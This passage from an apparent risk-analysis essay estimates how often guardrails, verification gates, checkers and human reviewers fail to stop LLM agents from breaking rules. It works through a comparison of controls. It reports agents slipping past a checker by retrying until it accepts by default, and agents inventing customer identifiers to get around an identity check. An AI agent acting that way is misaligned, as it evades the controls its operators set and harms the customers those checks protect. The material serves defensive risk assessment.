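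Without the guardrails, the agent broke at least one enforceable rule in between 20% and 78% of runs, although its instructions contained the rules. The lowest figure was for GPT-5 on airline tasks, where GPT-4o broke rules in 52% of runs. The highest was for GPT-5 with general-purpose tools on medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to cause a violation. With guardrails, Hong and colleagues report 0%. This figure follows from the design rather than from measurement, because the program that defines a violation also blocks it.

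A failure probability of zero is therefore reasonable for the rule as coded, if the check runs on every relevant call. The programmer may still have coded the wrong rule, and repeating the check doesn't help because the mistake affects every call in the same way. The other 26% of the requirements, such as a ban on unsupported information, still need a failure rate because a person or a language model has to judge each case.

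In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four checks, which they call gates, to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on 50 airline tasks, with five runs of each. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a replication with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain. The checks helped because the airline's tools carried out forbidden changes without an error message, which left the booking records wrong.

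In a wider audit, all 161 blocks by a gate against ineligible cancellations were justified, but only 2 of 42 blocks by a gate for baggage rules were. These figures are not failure probabilities in the sense used here, because they don't count the violations that got past each gate. Even the first gate may have missed some.

Reddy and colleagues also chose to let a call go ahead if a gate crashes. A risk model of this system should therefore include the crash rate in the gate's failure probability. If the system blocked the call instead, a crash would delay the task but not cause a violation.

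### Blocking an action does not finish the task

An agent often tries something else after a refusal, so a control may face several attempts at the same goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights a result known as the verifier tax. In one experiment, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules.

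Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open-weight models on airline and shopping tasks. Their abstract gives the 94% as a share of unsafe actions, but their introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the checker intervened. A run with an intervention can also contain a violation that the checker missed, so it would be a mistake to enter 6% as the checker's failure probability.

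Persistent agents could also get past the checker, because after three attempts in one turn the system accepted the last proposal by default. If a checker has a 10% chance of missing each attempt, an agent has a 27% chance of getting past it in three tries, but automatic acceptance raises that to 100%. The same language model proposed and checked the actions, which is a likely shared cause of failure. Many violations involved agents inventing customer identifiers to get around an identity check.

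After an intervention, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the more complex shopping tasks. Checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier tax as very low because nobody has replicated the figures. However, they cite another benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while fully following the safety rules.

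The experiments with exact checks had better results. Hong and colleagues found that task completion stayed about the same or improved, and suggest that clear error messages helped agents find a permitted alternative. But in one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. The studies used different models and checks, so they don't show which difference mattered most. A risk model needs a separate outcome for completing the task within the rules, because a control that blocks every leak may also prevent the agent from doing its job.

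### Are the numbers good enough to use?

The strongest argument against using failure probabilities is that nobody knows them very precisely. Among the studies of clearly harmful requests, reviewers' failure rates ranged from 24% with a consequence summary to 86% in Anthropic's experiment. Attackers also look for the cases that a control misses, so a rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may not last. Defenders look for these cases too. Anthropic improved its classifier using attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the rate on real traffic.

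A figure such as "13.2% residual risk" would hide all this uncertainty. But a yes-or-no model also assigns failure probabilities: 0% to every working control and 100% to every missing one. Those values are usually less accurate than a rough range.

Ranges can be enough to choose between controls. Suppose an agent has all four capabilities, a reviewer who misses between 24% and 86% of leaks by message, and a sandbox that fails 5% of the time. The operator can either improve the sandbox so that it fails only 1% of the time, or add a message filter that fails 10% of the time. If failures are independent, the residual risks are:

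| Change | Reviewer misses 24% | Reviewer misses 86% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | 87% |
| better sandbox | 25% | 86% |
| added filter | 7% | 13% |

The filter is the better choice across the whole range, even without assuming independence, because the risk is at most 10% + 5% = 15% with the filter and at least the reviewer's own 24% with the better sandbox. The operator cannot tell from these figures whether the agent would meet a limit of 10%, since the range with the filter extends from 7% to 13%. To find out, the operator would have to test the actual reviewers late in a working session, with the prompts they normally see.
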